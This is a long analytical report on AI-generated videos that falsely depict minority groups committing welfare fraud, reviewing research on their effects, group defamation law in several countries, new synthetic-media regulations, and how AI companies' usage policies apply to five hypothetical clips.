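The achievement-gap video also didn't change how much priority viewers gave to closing the gap. Gilliam's 5% result is therefore the main sign that seeing a photo for a few seconds can shift views on spending. But in his experiment, people who saw either photo opposed welfare spending *less* than people who saw no photo.

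### From opinions to attacks

The Slovak scapegoating game measured what people did with money. Bauer and colleagues found that when one stranger destroyed another's earnings, students took about 8 cents per euro destroyed from an innocent bystander if he was Slovak, and about 16 cents if he was Roma. If the wrongdoer destroyed the full 8 euros, that comes to roughly 0.64 euros from a Slovak bystander and 1.28 euros from a Roma one.

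The students punished Roma bystanders more regardless of whether the wrongdoer was Roma or Slovak. If they had been holding the Roma responsible as a group, the extra punishment should have appeared only when a Roma had done the damage. So an injustice to someone from their own group was enough to bring out the discrimination. The researchers ran the same game with 484 young Roma and found no similar bias against Slovak bystanders.

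A clip about welfare fraud could plausibly have the same effect, because it shows majority viewers an injustice, someone taking their taxes, and a member of a minority to be angry at. One explanation the researchers couldn't rule out is that students resented seeing a Roma bystander end up with more money than the Slovak victim, because they thought of Roma as people who live on benefits. The food-stamp clips appeal to a similar resentment.

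But nobody in the experiment watched a clip, and anonymously taking about a euro from a stranger is very different from harassing one in the street. Punishing someone also cost participants little, and Bauer and colleagues say people might behave differently if it cost more.

Outside the laboratory, people do attack members of a group for what others in it have done. Bruneau and colleagues cite a several-fold increase in anti-Muslim hate crimes in the United States after terrorist attacks by Muslims. But those increases followed real killings with huge news coverage, and it would be very difficult to isolate the effect of fake videos. In Minnesota, the AI clips appeared within weeks of real prosecutions, Nick Shirley's daycare video and the president's insults. If attacks on Somalis rose that winter, any of these could be the reason.

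These experiments don't address whether minority members feel confident of being accepted. Gilliam's results are for white viewers, and Bruneau and colleagues excluded Muslims. Bauer and colleagues recruited Roma, but only to see whom they would punish. A suitable study might ask Somali Minnesotans whether they expect fair treatment from neighbours, employers and the police, and then ask again after a wave of clips. Their answers might not depend on whether they believed the clips, because someone who knows that a clip is fake can still read the comments from people who believe it.

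### Does it help to know that a clip is fake?

Michael Huggins, of the racial justice organisation Color of Change, told Axios that even when people know an image is false, it "still goes into their psyche." If he is right, labels would do little to counter the effect of these images.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested something similar in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched what looked like secret footage of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting he had taken a bribe. Some first saw a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt on a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) through 0 ("impossible to say") to +3 (definitely guilty).

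In the second experiment, Carter's average guilt rating was 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 among those who saw the specific warning. A control group, which watched a version in which slot-machine noise drowned out the confession, gave him an average of −0.29. The warning therefore removed a bit over 60% of the video's effect. In all three experiments, roughly half of the people who had seen a warning and agreed that the video was fake still used it to conclude that the person was guilty.

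It's not clear how irrational this is. Carter doesn't exist, so participants had to make sense of a story, and in a story a confession scene usually reveals something about the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the task's framing could explain part of the result. Participants were also judging one man, so the experiments didn't measure beliefs about a group. A viewer of clip A can decide that the woman is invented and still believe afterward that people like her cheat.

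They also found that a vague warning can do harm. A reminder that deepfakes exist lowered Carter's guilt rating to 0.73, almost as far as the specific warning did, without making people any more likely to think the video was fake. The reminder also lowered the rating from 2.18 to 1.49 among people who watched a real actor confess. Apparently it made them trust video less in general.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, with 1,250 British residents each, that confirmed the main result. A synthetic witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run, and a warning again reduced the video's effect without removing it. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard that the witness had fraud convictions, but the warning and the convictions together cut the effect by only about half.

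The first experiment also varied the witness's accent, with the same mixed-race woman speaking in either a British or an Indian accent. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, viewers trusted the Indian accent more. When they heard it, they were more inclined to think the politician guilty and less inclined to think the video fake. One possible reason is that British listeners notice the flaws in a synthetic British voice but miss them in a less familiar one. If so, majority viewers may be especially bad at spotting fakes of minority speakers. But the accent had a much smaller effect than the warning, and the finding comes from one actress and two voices.

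*No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2025) used pictures that are much closer to scapegoating media. The researchers made AI images for fake social media posts and showed one post to each of 1,018 people in the Netherlands. About half saw a post about immigration, such as one showing refugees pitching tents in a public park, with a caption about the public's outrage. The post carried an AI label, a fact-checker's label, a community note (a correction written by other users) or none of these.

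Across all the posts, none of the three corrections (a community note, an AI label and a fact-check) made a significant difference. For the immigration posts, the community note reduced belief that the event had happened from 3.31 to 2.56 on a seven-point scale, or 0.37 standard deviations, while the AI label and the fact-check had no clear effect. This is discouraging for AI labels, because the one in the experiment also told readers that the claim was misleading, which makes it stronger than a bare "Made with AI" tag. But the three corrections were worded almost identically apart from the source, and each immigration group had only about 130 people, so the note's apparent advantage could be partly luck.

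Weikmann and colleagues asked whether people believed the tents were real, but not whether the picture changed their opinion of refugees. One can change without the other. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports on an experiment in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did nothing to repair the politicians' reputations.

Labels have even less effect on how persuasive written arguments are. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) covers a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans. Most people believed the labels on messages about public policy, but the messages were just as persuasive with them. That's fairly reasonable, because an argument can be good no matter who wrote it. But a street interview is supposed to be evidence that something happened, so a label should destroy its value as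 evidence if people take the label in.

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photo or a matching AI image. Participants were poor at remembering which kind they had seen, many thought even the real photo was AI-generated, and labels did little to correct these mistakes.

Huggins is therefore partly right. A fake video often keeps some of its effect on viewers who know it is fake, at least on how they judge the person in it. A labelled clip may also leave them thinking worse of a whole ethnic group, but that is still only a reasonable guess.

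### One video in a laboratory, many in a feed

Most of these experiments showed people one video or image and questioned them within minutes. The worry about scapegoating media is that people see dozens of clips over months, between other videos, while half paying attention. The effect of that exposure could be larger or smaller than the effect measured in the laboratory.

The main reason to expect less harm is that the effects can fade. The effect of the achievement-gap video was gone after two weeks, and PsyPost reports that the bad feeling towards the deepfaked politicians had mostly gone within a week. But Bruneau, Kteily and Urbiola (2020), in *A collective blame hypocrisy intervention enduringly reduces hostility towards Muslims*, found that pointing out the hypocrisy of collective blame reduced hostility, and that the reduction was still present a month and a year later. Their exercise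 made people notice an inconsistency in their own thinking, which may have a longer-lasting effect than a clip somebody scrolls past. Still, the study shows that hostility to a group doesn't always return to its old level.

Fading also matters less if new clips keep arriving. Suppose one clip raises hostility by 0.3 standard deviations, half of the effect disappears every week, and a new clip arrives each week. If the effects add up, the increase in hostility just after each clip climbs towards 0.6, twice the effect of a single viewing. If people get bored or suspicious instead, it might never get above 0.3. We can't tell from experiments with a single exposure which is closer to the truth.

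Evidence on whether repetition makes AI-generated media more believable is mixed. *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?* (Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated images they had seen before as more credible than new ones, whether the images were real or AI-generated. According to Tel Aviv University's *Seeing Is Believing?*, the effect was stronger among people who were generally sceptical of images. In the experiment with deepfaked politicians, however, repetition didn't make the wild claims more believable. Neither study quite matches a social media feed, where viewers tend to see different invented people make the same accusation.

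Research on chatbots gives the best reason not to take laboratory results too literally. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 people who first spent four weeks getting used to a custom chatbot. Over the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single, openly persuasive conversation in a survey moved others' views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

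The small effect was due in large part to how rarely the subject came up. Although the researchers tried to prompt more conversations about economics, 40% of the people with the persuasive chatbot had still not had a conversation that mentioned basic income after eight weeks. If the chatbot affected only the other 60%, its average effect on them was still only about 0.06. The weekly surveys also showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

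A chatbot can influence someone's view of food stamps only if the subject comes up in conversation, but a recommendation system can show a clip of a fake confession to someone who never asked about them. That person may still ignore the clip, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary life than in the laboratory, though there's no good reason to assume that the difference is also tenfold.

In a better experiment, researchers could ask volunteers to install software that hides racist videos from half of them for several months, and then compare the two halves' views of the groups involved. They wouldn't have to show anyone extra racist videos, but they would need a classifier that could find the videos and enough volunteers who normally see them.

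### Do the clips only reach people who already agree?

A sceptic can accept all of these experiments and still doubt that the clips have much effect on social media. Researchers choose who watches in an experiment, whereas social media users choose whom to follow, and recommendation systems show them more of what they already watch. On this view, someone who sees forty videos of Black women boasting about food stamps probably already had firm opinions about welfare, so the videos are unlikely to change them.

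Some of the known cases fit this. The influencer who fell for the Atlanta clip was posting to people who had chosen to follow a right-wing account, and the X account behind the London clip attracts people who already like its jokes. But those were copies and later posts. We don't know who saw the original Atlanta video on TikTok, where the recommendation system shows people many accounts they don't follow. Angry comments also help spread a clip, so some of its viewers may hate it.

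The experiments also give some reason to think that people with hostile views can still be influenced. Weikmann and colleagues found that the community note on the immigration images worked best on participants with strong anti-immigrant views. These participants were willing to give up the belief that refugees had just taken over a park, which is different from a general dislike of immigration. If a note can remove such a belief, a convincing picture or a video of a confession could presumably create one, even in someone who already dislikes the group.

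The effects may not be confined to conservatives. In Gilliam's experiment, the white viewers with the most liberal views on gender roles became the most hostile to Black people after seeing the white Rhonda. This is weak evidence, because liberal views on gender aren't the same as liberal views on race, and the finding shares the study's statistical weaknesses.

To settle this question, researchers would need a platform's viewing records for people who had answered questions about minorities before the clips appeared. They could then see how many views came from people with neutral or friendly opinions, and whether those opinions changed.

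Even if the sceptic is right about the audience, that mainly answers worries about public opinion and policy. The people most likely to harass a Somali daycare owner probably already disliked Somalis, and a clip could give them a reason to act without changing their opinion. The owner can also feel less safe opening the door, whether or not the clip changed anyone's mind.

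## What does the law offer a group that is falsely accused?

Nick Shirley, whose daycare video set off the AI clips about Somali Minnesotans, withdrew a different accusation in November 2026. His video about food-stamp fraud in Seattle had shown a woman trying to use a benefit card at Lam's Seafood, a local grocery. In his correction, he said he had found no evidence that the shop had committed fraud or colluded with her (KIRO 7, *Nick Shirley retracts claims linking Seattle’s Lam’s Seafood to alleged food stamp*, 2026). Schulze (2026), in *Reality bites MAGA media star in rare victory for truth*, attributes the retraction to a cease-and-desist demand and a Washington state law that gives people 30 days to correct a false statement and limit their liability. Schulze is openly hostile to Shirley, but the explanation is plausible.

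Lam's could threaten to sue because people knew which shop Shirley meant. An honest Somali daycare owner can't make the same threat against Judged4life, because its videos don't identify any real owner.

### Who could sue over clip A?

Someone who sues for defamation has to show that the false statement was about them. The woman in clip A doesn't exist, so she can't sue. But a story about an invented person can defame a real one by accident. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), an English newspaper had printed a comic sketch about a made-up churchwarden called Artemus Jones, who was in France with a woman who wasn't his wife. A real barrister named Artemus Jones sued and won, because people who knew him thought the sketch was about him.

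A real woman who looked like the figure in A could try the same argument. It would be harder to win in the United States today, because she would also have to show that the maker was at least careless. Her resemblance to the figure would also be weaker evidence than an unusual name.

The Digital Media Law Project's *Who Can Sue For Defamation* explains that members of a group generally can't sue over a statement about the group unless the group is so small that people would reasonably take the statement to be about each member, or the circumstances point to one member. Courts have often allowed claims from groups of 25 or fewer, though that number isn't a strict limit.

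According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1977), a court ruled in a 1952 case that the 382 saleswomen at the Neiman-Marcus department store were too large a group to sue over an accusation that they were prostitutes. It allowed claims by models and salesmen to go ahead because the store had only nine models and 25 salesmen.

Clip A fails this test by a wide margin, since the group in it probably has many thousands of members. Even a tiny group would have a problem, because an accusation against one unidentified member doesn't amount to an accusation against everyone. In the 1977 case, all 21 officers on a police force sued over a newspaper item about one unnamed officer, and they lost for that reason. Clip B's caption, "they all do it", does accuse everyone, but the group is still too large.

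Some courts are more flexible about group size. In 2014, *Rolling Stone* published a false story about a gang rape at a University of Virginia fraternity. Its reporter, who put the fraternity's membership at about 82, said on a podcast that it seemed "impossible to imagine" that members didn't know about it. In 2017 a federal appeals court let members whom the story hadn't named sue as a small group. Mahoney (2019), in *Elias v. Rolling Stone*, argues that the court should have kept to the limit of 25, because looser rules would discourage journalists from exposing problems in police departments, film companies and fraternities.

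Even the looser rule does not come close to covering a group as large as the 84,000 Somali Minnesotans. If someone captioned clip A with the name of a real daycare that has 12 employees and claimed that all of them were involved in the fraud, each employee might have a case under that rule. The maker of a clip can therefore reduce the legal risk by accusing a larger group.

A claimant would also need someone to sue. The owner of Judged4life is unknown, and Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

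### The rise and decline of group libel

David Riesman, a lawyer who later became a famous sociologist, thought this gap was dangerous. *Another History of Free Speech* (1989) places him among writers who around 1940 re-examined the Supreme Court's free-speech opinions. His 1942 article *Democracy and Defamation* described a "systematic avalanche of falsehoods" about the groups, classes and races of the western world. Riesman accepted that such attacks were old, but he thought it was new that public opinion controlled politics and that people were systematically manipulating it with calculated lies. He was writing during the war against Nazi Germany, where such manipulation had worked very well.

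Ten years later, Justice Felix Frankfurter quoted those passages in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952). Joseph Beauharnais was president of the White Circle League, which wanted to keep Black people out of white neighbourhoods in Chicago. In January 1950 he organised volunteers to hand out a leaflet on street corners. It contained a petition to the mayor and city council, a membership form and a warning about the "rapes, robberies, knives, guns and marijuana of the negro". A court fined him $200 under a 1917 Illinois law.

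That law made it a crime to exhibit a publication that "portrays depravity, criminality, unchastity, or lack of virtue" of citizens of any race or religion, if it exposed them to contempt or was likely to cause a riot. It expressly covered plays and moving pictures. Its sponsor, the Black legislator Robert Jackson, wanted to stop screenings of *The Birth of a Nation*, a 1915 film in which a fictional Black man chases a white woman to her death. The law therefore covered portrayals of fictional people, and it is probably the closest American law has come to covering clip A. A prosecutor would still have had to argue that one woman's confession portrays the criminality of a "class of citizens".

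The Supreme Court upheld the conviction five to four. Frankfurter reasoned that libel had never counted as protected speech, and that falsely calling one man a rapist or a robber was plainly libel. A state could therefore punish the same accusation against a group, unless doing so served no purpose. He thought Illinois's long history of race riots gave it a purpose. He added that legislators could reasonably believe that a man's job, education and dignity depend as much on his group's reputation as on his own merits.

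Beauharnais had offered to prove that crime was more common in Black districts, that Black people had committed three particular crimes, and that property values fell when Black families moved in. The offer failed because Illinois law required him to show good motives as well as truth. Frankfurter also doubted that these facts would cover everything in his accusations. The Minnesota montage could be answered the same way, because a real $250 million fraud doesn't prove a claim about Somalis in general.

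The four dissenters had different objections. Justice Hugo Black argued that criminal libel had always concerned false charges against individuals, mostly in private feuds, and that extending it to "huge groups" turned it into censorship of public debate. The leaflet was a petition to elected officials. Black also warned that another state could use a similar law to jail people for advocating racial equality. He quoted an old line to minorities who might welcome the decision: "Another such victory and I am undone." Justice Stanley Reed thought words such as "virtue" and "derision" were too vague for a criminal law. Justice William O. Douglas would have required the state to show a "clear and present" danger, according to the encyclopedia article *Group Libel*. Justice Robert Jackson thought states had some room to punish group libel, but that Beauharnais hadn't had a fair chance to defend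 himself.

The Supreme Court has never directly reversed the decision, as *Today in Civil Liberties History* points out, but later rulings have removed most of its legal support. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Court held that libel law has to satisfy the First Amendment. It also refused to let a city commissioner treat criticism of the police as an attack on himself, which made it harder to turn a statement about a group into one about a person. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) limited punishment for inflammatory speech to incitement of imminent lawless action. *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992) struck down a ban on symbols that arouse anger on the basis of race or religion. *Beauharnais v. Illinois*, a page by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, also lists *Matal v. Tam*, in which the Court held that the government can't refuse to register trademarks because they disparage people.

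The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Beauharnais v. Illinois* concludes that the decision "may retain little if any force". Illinois itself repealed the law in 1961. A state could in theory pass a new one, with a proper truth defence and a requirement that the speaker knew the accusation was false, and clip A would be a better test case than a petition because nobody needs to fake evidence to express an opinion. Even so, a law that singled out lies about race would probably fail under *R.A.V.*

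### Waldron's argument and its critics

The best-known modern defence of these laws, Jeremy Waldron's *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), argues that hate speech is best understood as group defamation. People need to be able to go to work, send their children to school and walk down the street without having to prove each time that they belong there. A decent society assures them that they can, without anyone having to think about it. Posters and leaflets that describe a minority as criminals or animals undermine that assurance, and other bigots learn from them that they aren't alone.

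On Waldron's view, the law protects the individual members, whose standing depends partly on what people say about all of them. He doesn't want to protect a group's beliefs from criticism, or its members from being offended. He also limits the argument to a person's *basic* standing as a member of society. This makes clip A a hard case. False accusations of crime are central to what he means by group defamation, but selling food stamps is a fairly petty crime, and plenty of people cheat on their taxes without anyone wanting to exclude them from society. A feed full of clips that show Somalis as fraudsters begging for deportation fits his description much better than clip A does on its own.

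Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, objected that banning such speech damages democracy. He argued that a majority can fairly force a bigot to obey laws against discrimination only if the bigot had a chance to speak against them. Waldron replied that this condition is too generous to the bigot. Britain bans incitement to racial hatred, and it's hard to believe that this makes its laws against discrimination illegitimate.

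Dworkin's argument is also weaker for fabricated evidence than for opinions. Someone who thinks immigrants abuse the welfare system can say so without inventing an immigrant who confesses to it. But this distinction does little to weaken his argument when applied to the White House's cartoon trailer, which expresses an opinion and isn't presented as evidence.

Robert Mark Simpson's *Dignity, Harm, and Hate Speech* (2013) questions whether Waldron has shown that hate speech undermines people's standing or that bans restore it. This is a good objection, and it also applies to scapegoating media, since the experiments on hostile videos provide very little evidence on whether minority members feel accepted.

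Black's objection, that officials will use the law against the wrong people, has the most evidence behind it. Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, argues this at length in *HATE* (2018). An especially clear example comes from India, where the newspaper editor Patricia Mukhim wrote a Facebook post in 2020 asking the authorities in Meghalaya to act against people who had attacked members of a local minority. Police opened a case against her for promoting enmity between communities, which ended only with a Supreme Court ruling in 2021.

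### Countries that protect groups

French law best fits the case of a falsely accused group. The press law of 1881 defines defamation as the "allegation or imputation of a fact" that damages someone's honour or reputation. A separate provision covers defamation of "a person or a group of persons" because of their origin or membership of a particular ethnicity, nation, race or religion. The accusation must be specific enough to prove or disprove, and vaguer abuse falls under racial insult. Established anti-racism associations can join a case as civil parties, so no individual has to show that the accusation was about them personally.

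Clip B would probably qualify, because "They sell their benefits" is a specific factual accusation. Clip A is less certain. The French definition covers indirect accusations, and it covers targets the speaker doesn't name if people can identify them from the words. A prosecutor could argue that "we" plus the woman's appearance is enough. The defence would answer that "we" could be her household.

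Germany's section 130 has a higher threshold. It punishes anyone who "incites hatred" against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, or who attacks the human dignity of others by "insulting, maliciously maligning or defaming" such a group. The main offence also requires that the speech be likely to disturb the public peace, though a separate paragraph on distributing material doesn't. German courts find an attack on human dignity only when the speaker denies that the group's members are equal human beings with a right to live in the community. Damaging the group's reputation isn't enough. Clip E, with its dehumanising comparison, could well meet this test. Clip A almost certainly wouldn't, and even Clip B would be doubtful.

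Ordinary German insult law offers large groups little help either. In its 1995 decision on the slogan "soldiers are murderers", the Constitutional Court reasoned that the larger the group, the less a general statement about it affects any one member. The American rule about small groups rests on much the same reasoning.

India's criminal code, which took effect in 2024, has two relevant offences. Section 196 covers promoting "disharmony or feelings of enmity, hatred or ill-will" between religious, racial and other groups. Section 353 covers statements containing "false information, rumour or alarming news" that are intended or likely to have the same effect. Section 353 seems to fit clip A closely, because it covers falsehoods that harm relations between groups and doesn't require an insult. But it would be hard to prove that a friendly confession about food aid is likely to promote hatred.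 The Supreme Court has held that the older version of section 196 requires prosecutors to prove intent, and that would be hard if the maker just wanted views.

An Indian court also can't take up these charges without official approval, which for section 196 must come from the central or state government. The BJP ran both governments when its Assam branch posted "Assam without BJP" in September 2025, which makes its opponents' decision to go to the Supreme Court easier to understand.

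The European Court of Human Rights has gone further than any of these national laws in letting individuals complain about attacks on their group. In *Budinova and Chaprazov v. Bulgaria* (2021), two Roma applicants had sued a party leader who repeatedly described Roma as exceptionally prone to crime, although he hadn't mentioned either of them. The Bulgarian courts dismissed their claim. The European Court ruled that the dismissal violated their right to private life and their protection from discrimination, because severe enough stereotyping of a group can affect its members' sense of their own worth.

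To decide whether statements were bad enough, the court looked at how vulnerable the group was, what the speaker said, how far the statements reached and who made them. By those criteria, a sustained campaign by a party leader might qualify, but a single clip from an anonymous TikTok account probably would not. The court has also accepted criminal punishment for similar material, voting four to three in *Féret v. Belgium* (2009) to uphold the conviction of a party leader whose leaflets portrayed immigrants as criminals who exploited Belgium's benefits. Their message is close to clip A's, but Féret presented it as open political campaigning rather than a fake interview.

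These laws can also affect platforms without a court case. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, anyone can notify a platform of content that is illegal in a member state, and the platform has to deal with the notice. Someone in France could report clip B this way, though a moderator would have to apply French defamation law to a 15-second video.

### What the newer AI laws cover

Most laws written specifically for synthetic media either protect an identifiable person or require a label. The table shows the main duties in force in early December 2026.

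| Rule | In force from | Who must act | Does it cover an invented person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, removal of intimate images | 19 May 2026 | Platforms | No |
| EU ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate material | 2 December 2026 | AI companies and users | No |
| EU disclosure of deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | People and organisations using AI tools | Probably |
| EU machine-readable marking | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December for older ones | AI companies | Yes |
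| India's labelling rules | 20 February 2026 | Platforms and AI services | Yes |

American law requires platforms to remove intimate images, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Nobody can make that request for an invented woman. Several US states also have deepfake laws that protect candidates before elections, or performers' voices and faces, but these too cover only real people.

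*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act to add the EU's new ban, which starts on 2 December according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The regulation's explanatory text excludes material that doesn't show an identifiable person, even if it contains nudity. That is reasonable for a law about sexual abuse and consent, but it means that the strictest new rule on synthetic media doesn't apply to clip A.

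The EU's disclosure duty is much more relevant. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, quotes the AI Act's definition of a deepfake as AI-made media that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. Read literally, "existing persons" would exclude the woman in A. But the guidelines the European Commission published in July 2026 include people who "can plausibly exist" and realistic AI avatars, according to the European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could still read the definition literally.

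Reed Smith's *Always read the label* adds that the definition doesn't require intent to deceive, so there is no need to work out whether a channel like Judged4life is after money, laughs or political change. Satirists get some flexibility in how they disclose, but they aren't simply exempt.

The duty still has a large gap, because it covers only people who use an AI system and exempts those who do so for purely personal, non-professional reasons. Conventus Law, writing about the draft guidelines, says this exemption is narrow and wouldn't protect somebody who shares a deepfake of a mayor to criticise local policy. By the same reasoning, it might not protect the maker of a clip about welfare fraud. But the draft also says the duty doesn't cover those who merely pass content on, including platforms. Someone who downloads a labelled copy of A, crops out the label and reposts it may therefore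 have no duty to disclose anything.

Machine-readable marking is supposed to help with such copies. Lawmakers gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The delay didn't apply to the disclosure of deepfakes, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Large AI companies have a good reason to comply, because breaking the transparency rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Lexgo, *The AI Act's Transparency Obligations*, 2026). The owner of an anonymous channel has much less to fear, because a regulator would have to find them first.

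The Digital Services Act separately lists prominent labels among the measures that very large platforms can use to reduce the risks they create. Sekwenz found about 153 million entries for synthetic media up to April 2026 in the EU database where platforms report their moderation decisions. About 85% of the entries were for removing content, and under 1% were for labelling it. Platforms may have removed most of this media for reasons other than its being synthetic, such as nudity or spam, and they may apply many labels without reporting them.

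India's rules require AI services to label realistic synthetic media and embed lasting metadata in it. Large platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic, and check the answer. Services that offer AI tools must also block synthetic media that deceptively shows an event as having really happened. A regulator could perhaps apply that requirement to clip A's fake street interview.

The disclosure duty would apply equally to clip C, with its majority speaker, because neither the Indian nor the European rules depend on whom a clip accuses. Labels are also only a partial remedy for people who see the clip. A labelled copy of clip B would meet the duty even if "they all do it" were still written underneath.

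## What do AI companies' usage policies say?

Clip A is almost certainly legal in the United States, but the company whose model produced it could still close the user's account if the clip breaks its usage policy. Whether it does depends on a few words in the policy, and that wording differs a lot between companies.

Four policies show the range of rules AI companies set. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November, and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) on 14 August. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes the chatbot Grok. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is by far the most detailed of the four. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the oldest. Google last changed it ten months before the food-stamp clips spread, so it wasn't written in response to them.

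### Who makes video generators?

OpenAI has stopped offering a video generator, at least for now. Its announcement *Sora 2 is here* (2025) now carries a notice directing visitors to ChatGPT's image tool. The Keyword's *OpenAI shuts down Sora killing Disney deal* reported that ChatGPT would stop making videos from text prompts as well. According to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*, the company dropped Sora while cutting "side projects" that used a lot of server capacity, while xAI and Google continued with video. OpenAI's policy still applies to images, synthetic voices and scripts, any of which someone could turn into a video with another company's tool.

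Google sells Veo. Grok also has an image and video tool, which Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* describes as built into the social network X. The most prominent Chinese competitor in spring 2026 was ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. According to The Keyword, it accepts text, images, audio and video, and makes clips of up to 20 seconds, which is long enough for the 15-second Atlanta interview. Chinese regulations in force since August 2023 forbid generative AI services from producing content that promotes ethnic hatred or discrimination, but they apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. For an American who used Seedance to make clip B, the main constraint would be ByteDance's own terms.

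Anthropic doesn't sell a video generator. Its model Claude mostly writes text and code, so Anthropic's usage policy would apply to the woman's script, a detailed prompt for another company's video model, or a program that posts forty such clips a day.

### The five clips under four policies

The table applies the published wording to clips A to E. "Clearly covered" means an ordinary reader would say the clip breaks a rule. "Arguable" means two careful reviewers could disagree, and "not covered" means no rule fits. The Anthropic column assumes that the clip's maker had Claude write the script and then posted the clip.

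| Clip | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: invented minority woman confesses, no label | Arguable | Arguable | Clearly covered | Arguable |
| B: A with "they all do it" | Arguable | Arguable | Clearly covered | Arguable |
| C: A with a majority speaker | Arguable | Arguable | Clearly covered | Arguable |
| D: labelled, accurate reconstruction | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
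| E: A with a slur and a dehumanising comparison | Arguable | Clearly covered | Clearly covered | Arguable |

A and C get the same verdict in every column. The policies can cover both clips as deception, and a rule against deception applies no matter who is speaking. This makes the rules even-handed, but most of them barely address what makes A worse than C.

The caption in B doesn't change the verdict either, but it gives a reviewer a better argument under three of the policies, because an explicit claim about a group is easier to call hateful or defamatory than an ambiguous "we".

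### Hate

Of the four companies, only Google names hate speech in its policy. It bans content that facilitates "hatred or hate speech" but defines neither term. E would count under any sensible definition. B accuses a whole ethnic group of cheating, which many reviewers would call hate speech, but a reviewer who checks for slurs, threats and dehumanising language would find none. The policy also bans "the insulting of others", and calling people welfare cheats is an insult. A insults nobody, so a reviewer could call it hate speech only by treating the woman's confession as an attack on her whole ethnic group.

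Anthropic bans the promotion of "hateful behavior" and of discriminatory practices based on race, religion, caste and other protected characteristics. This wording is about what people do, so it fits E much better than A, where the woman doesn't encourage viewers to do anything to anyone. If this were Anthropic's only relevant rule, the case that A violates its policy would be weak.

OpenAI's policy mentions hate only in the phrase "hate-based violence". Clip E has a slur and compares people to animals or vermin, but it doesn't call for violence, so a literal reader could let it through. OpenAI probably doesn't want to allow E, and its older rules were clearer. In a copy kept by WiredWhite, those rules prohibited sharing output that would "discriminate based on protected attributes" or promote "violence, hatred or the suffering of others." The present wording about defamation and hate-based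 violence was in place by the time OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) took effect on 29 October that year, the day after the Atlanta clip appeared on TikTok.

In its changelog, OpenAI describes that revision as a move to one set of rules for all its products and doesn't mention hate. So it may have cut the general clause for brevity rather than because it had changed its mind. Either way, a reviewer who has only the text can no longer apply that clause.

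Two other OpenAI documents partly filled the gap. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 2025) said OpenAI would remove content "glorifying hatred" from the Sora feed. But that rule governed what people saw inside the Sora app, and the food-stamp clips caused harm on TikTok and X. The February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, included the rule "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups", as listed in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Such a rule is addressed to the model rather than the customer, so it can lead ChatGPT to refuse a request for E but doesn't give OpenAI grounds to penalise somebody who got E made anyway.

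OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. Clip A is one such situation. A model with good judgment might ask what the interview is for or offer to add a label, whereas a list of banned topics would only let it accept or refuse.

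SpaceXSI's policy doesn't mention hate, but it forbids content that is illegal "in the relevant jurisdiction", so E could violate the policy in Germany but not in Texas. B might also violate it in France, where the law protects ethnic groups from defamation. The policy also includes the instruction to "be a good human". E's maker clearly violated this instruction, but no moderator could enforce it consistently.

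### Defamation and groups

OpenAI bans use of its services for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation". If "defamation" has its American legal meaning, it covers none of the invented clips, since nobody could sue over them. If it has its everyday meaning of damaging somebody's reputation with a lie, clip B fits well and clip A fairly well. The policy applies worldwide and doesn't specify which meaning applies. It says that OpenAI's rules are no substitute for legal requirements, which suggests that the rules and the law can differ, but not how they differ here.

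Meta has classed defamation with hate, which suggests the term could cover attacks on groups as well as individuals. The technical report for its Llama 2 model, quoted in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), gives "defamation, self-harm, eating disorders, discrimination" as examples of "hateful and harmful activities". But the report was describing what Meta trained that model to avoid, so it's weak evidence of how Meta would treat a customer's video today.

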